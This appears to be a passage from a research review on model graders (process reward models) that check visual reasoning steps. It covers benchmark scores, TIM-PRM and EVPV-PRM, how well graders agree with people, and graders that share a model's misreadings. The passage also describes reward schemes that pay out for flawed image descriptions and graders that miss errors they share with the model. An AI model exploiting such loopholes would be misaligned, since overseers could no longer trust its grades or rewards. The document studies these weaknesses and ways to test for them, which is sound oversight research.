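| Logical understanding | Misunderstands the question | 58 | 49 | 47 | 83 |
| Answer-reasoning inconsistency | Gives a correct answer that doesn't fit the reasoning before it | 79 | 52 | 68 | 86 |
| Tool invocation | Uses the crop or zoom tool wrongly | 5 | 38 | 58 | 82 |
| Redundant reasoning | Keeps going after an early step has settled the answer | 33 | 71 | 46 | 87 |

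Six of the twelve graders caught fewer than 5 percent of the tool errors, and none caught more than 45 percent of the relationship errors. Eight were best at catching answers that don't fit the reasoning, which a grader can often spot without looking at the picture.

The best overall scores are apparently lower than a grader could get by giving every step the same label. LLaVA-OneVision-7B had the highest accuracy, 52 percent, but a grader that called every step correct would score 53 percent. The model also caught fewer than 4 percent of the errors of any type. Ovis2-34B had the best F1 score, 46, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flagged steps that are errors. The F1 scores appear to be for wrong steps. If so, a grader that flagged every step would catch every error and be right about 41 percent of its flags, for an F1 score of about 58.

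Zhou and colleagues also report a bias towards approval. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 79 percent of correct samples correctly but only 39 percent of incorrect ones. Its overall accuracy should lie between these figures but is given as 37 percent, so the exact size of the bias is unclear. Accuracy also varied sharply from step to step, and most graders did worse on steps that extract part of the picture than on those written in words.

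The paper reports human accuracy on this benchmark as 81 percent in one place and 84 percent in another, so people also disagreed with the official labels on at least 16 percent of steps. The model graders date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

Even poor graders can be useful for choosing steps. Zhou and colleagues had models write eight versions of each step, for up to ten steps, and keep the version that a grader scored highest. Accuracy rose by 1 to 8 percent for most models, but hardly at all for Pixel-Reasoner. One of the graders, InternVL2.5-78B, caught only 0.3 percent of the tool errors in the benchmark. A gain in final-answer accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a grader can find faulty visual steps.

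A careful reader could find any of the seven types of error in the chain. A grader could get a perfect score on the benchmark and still be unable to tell when a chart's title had determined the model's answer, because detecting this requires an intervention.

### What training on visual errors adds

Researchers compare specialised graders on VisualProcessBench, a 2025 benchmark of reasoning steps labelled by people. They usually report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and wrong steps, so a grader can't do well just by approving every step.

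Kuang and colleagues trained a grader, TIM-PRM, to get information from the picture instead of relying on the reasoning it is grading. If a step describes a graph as a parabola, TIM-PRM can send a second model the question "What is the shape of the graph?" The second model doesn't receive the step, so the word "parabola" can't influence its answer. In one example, a step adds up a product's sales in four shops. TIM-PRM requests the four values, gets 119, 177, 116 and 159, and confirms the total of 571.

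The 8-billion-parameter version of TIM-PRM scored 61.7, hardly better than the 61.1 of Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it started from. It improved more at finding the first wrong step in a chain, from 17.2 to 26.4, though that is still low. The 2-billion-parameter version gained much more overall, from 51.1 to 60.3. Part of that gain came from giving chains with errors ten times the weight in training; with equal weights, the score was 56.7. But TIM-PRM asks questions on only about a fifth of steps, and no more often on wrong steps than on correct ones, so it judges most wrong steps without a second reading.

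Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, make the second reading routine. The model that solves the problem has to state which visual fact each step relies on, if any. A separate model reads the picture once and lists the facts it finds, such as lengths, table entries and which lines are parallel. The system then gives each of the solver's M claims a support score p_j between 0 and 1, and combines them into a reliability score:

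r = exp((1/M) Σ log(ε + p_j))

Here ε is a tiny number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. One bad reading is enough to make the whole chain suspect. If a chain reads four bars and the support scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.01, r is about 0.32, while an ordinary average would be 0.75.

The grader scores each step from −1 to 1, and the system multiplies the scores of visual steps by a factor between 0 and 1 that rises with r. This moves the scores of doubtful steps towards zero, but it also weakens the scores of the three correct readings. The multiplication can't turn a positive score into a negative one, so if the pass mark is zero, it can't change any step's verdict. The gains on VisualProcessBench would then presumably come from the list of facts, which the grader also receives.

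| Grader | Macro-F1 alone | Macro-F1 with the facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 53.6 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.5 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.1 | 68.6 |
| EVPV-PRM (trained by Wang and colleagues) | 62.1 | 67.5 |

Wang and colleagues built EVPV-PRM from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scores 51.0 according to Kuang and colleagues. Training on labelled steps therefore seems to add about 11 points, and the facts another 5. Comparisons between papers are rough, though, since VisualPRM scores 62.0 in one of these papers and 55.9 in the other, a bigger gap than many of the differences between graders.

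Shuffling the facts lowered EVPV-PRM's score to 59.8, which is worse than its score with no facts. Randomly changing more of the facts lowered the scores of all the graders tested. EVPV-PRM also depends on the solver to declare its visual claims. If a step relies on the picture but the solver doesn't say so, EVPV-PRM treats the step as needing no visual check.

EVPV-PRM also helped choose answers. InternVL2.5-38B got 45.4 percent of questions right across six benchmarks with a single attempt. Its score rose to 55.2 percent when EVPV-PRM chose from eight attempts, and to 50.7 percent with VisualPRM. With the smaller InternVL2.5-8B, the two graders led to nearly equal scores, 41.7 and 41.4 percent.

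### Grades as training rewards

*Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports that rewarding only final answers left perception errors almost as frequent as before training. In the paper's method, the model also answers separate questions about the picture. If it fails them, it isn't trained on its reasoning for that problem, even if its final answer was right.

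In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026), one model describes the image in writing, and a second model tries to answer the question from that description alone. The first model earns a reward for perception if the second answers correctly. But a description can contain errors and still lead to the correct answer. If the first model misread July's sales as 65, the second would still correctly conclude that the tent shop averaged more than 40 sales, and the first would earn the full reward.

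*Genesis* (2026) scores reasoning chains for logical validity, completeness and consistency. A step is valid if it follows from the earlier steps and the visual evidence, so a low validity score could mean either a misreading of the image or a bad inference. *StructReward* (2026) uses fixed rules instead of a learned grader. The rules compare the result of each step with the correct steps of a reference solution and ignore the explanation around it. This avoids the risk of a grader misreading the image, but the method can't check a new question from a user because it needs a reference solution.

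### How well model graders agree with people

Several results in earlier sections depend on a model's judgement, and the researchers tested those judgements against people in different ways.

For GPT-4o's judgements of crops, Liu and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement with people that corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was about 0.8 on V* Bench and between 0.70 and 0.77 on samples from HR-Bench, which is good agreement. But the averages hide a weakness on questions about where objects are relative to each other. This table gives the percentage of chains on those V* Bench questions whose crops were enough to answer from, according to each judge:

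| Model that made the crops | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o in three settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 10 | 13 | 19 to 31 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 31 | 32 | 38 to 46 |
| SCCM | 38 | 37 | 55 to 62 |

GPT-4o was too generous every time, and changing its prompt or randomness setting moved the results by up to 12 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's grades were very close to people's here, but it was too strict when grading whether Pixel-Reasoner's crops were relevant to that model's answers. It rated the crops relevant in 25 percent of chains, while people did so in 37 percent. All the judges still ranked SCCM's crops first overall, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the exact scores.

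The check in *See2Think* is weaker. Yan and colleagues showed two annotators GPT-5.4's scores and explanations for 240 chains and asked whether they were reasonable. People who see a score first may accept one they wouldn't have chosen on their own. The annotators also had different standards. One called 84 percent of the rendering scores fully reasonable, and the other 57 percent.

Uppaal and colleagues compared models' counts of ungrounded sentences with people's. Claude 4 Sonnet had an intraclass correlation of 0.69, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both had 0.66, and the older LLaVA-NeXT had 0.45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seemed far better when the researchers tested it against Claude 4 Sonnet's labels instead of human ones, with an F1 of 97.8 on ungrounded sentences. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the two Claude models share some judgements that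 people don't.

Agreement with people is also limited evidence of a grader's accuracy because people make mistakes. Suppose a grader and a person agree on 90 percent of steps, and the person is right on 90 percent. The grader's accuracy could then be anywhere from 80 to 100 percent. It is 100 percent if they disagree only where the person is wrong. It is 80 percent if they disagree only where the person is right, because the grader is wrong on those steps and also repeats the person's mistakes on another 10 percent.

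A grader's agreement with human annotators is least reliable as evidence of correctness for errors that many people make, such as the bar-tip error, because the annotators may make them too. High agreement shows that the grader can stand in for the annotators, but checking whether its grades are correct requires images whose contents are known.

### When the model and its grader misread the same picture

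A grader that can read a picture correctly may still approve a misreading because it accepts the chain's description. An independent question like TIM-PRM's should help in that case, but not when the grader misreads the picture in the same way as the model, because the grader will then give the same wrong answer.

Suppose a model and its grader each misread a certain kind of bar in a chart 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both misread the same bar 1 percent of the time. If the grader also misreads 80 percent of the bars that the model gets wrong, both misread the same bar 8 percent of the time, and the grader misses most of the model's errors. Having the grader pick the best of eight reasoning chains doesn't solve this, because a grader that reads a bar as 30 instead of 35 will mark down the chains that read it correctly and choose one that shares its mistake.

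The obvious remedy is a grader from a different family of models. Uppaal and colleagues tried different detectors in their repair procedure, on 300 questions answered by ThinkLite-VL, a model built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Detector | Ungrounded perception sentences (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 35.0 |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1 | 32.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7 | 39.7 |

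Only the detector from another model family, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raised accuracy. But the gain was only 14 questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may just be a better detector. Models from different developers can also make the same errors. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* found that models that fail the same visual task often fail for the same reason.

Many systems use models from a single family. TIM-PRM, for example, is a version of Qwen3-VL, and so are the model that answers its questions and the model that wrote its training examples. Using a larger model to answer the questions made little difference. The 2-billion-parameter TIM-PRM scored 58.6 when a 2-billion-parameter model answered its questions, 60.7 with an 8-billion-parameter model, and 60.3 with a 30-billion-parameter model.

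A program that measures the picture would be a more independent check. If 60 tents take up 300 pixels on the chart, a bar 175 pixels high represents 35 tents, regardless of how a model reads the chart. The program still has to find the right bar and match it to the scale, and that can fail too. Uppaal and colleagues tried giving their judge object positions from a detection program, but dropped the idea because the positions were too unreliable. Measurement is most promising for charts and figures with clean edges, and much less so for photographs.

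Developers can also plant errors to find out in advance what a grader misses. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) takes chains with correct answers and inserts one error, such as a misread object, without changing the answer. The grader has to prefer the original chain. The benchmark uses questions that several models consistently answer correctly, so it can reveal a grader that doesn't check the image carefully, but it probably can't reveal a picture that all the models misread.

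An overseer could find those pictures by drawing charts from known tables, including charts with crowded bars, unusual scales and other features that models find hard. For each chart, the overseer would give the grader one reasoning chain with the correct reading and another with a plausible wrong one. If the grader approves "June is 30" as readily as "June is 35", its approval is no evidence of the height of June's bar, even if the grader often agrees with other models or with people.
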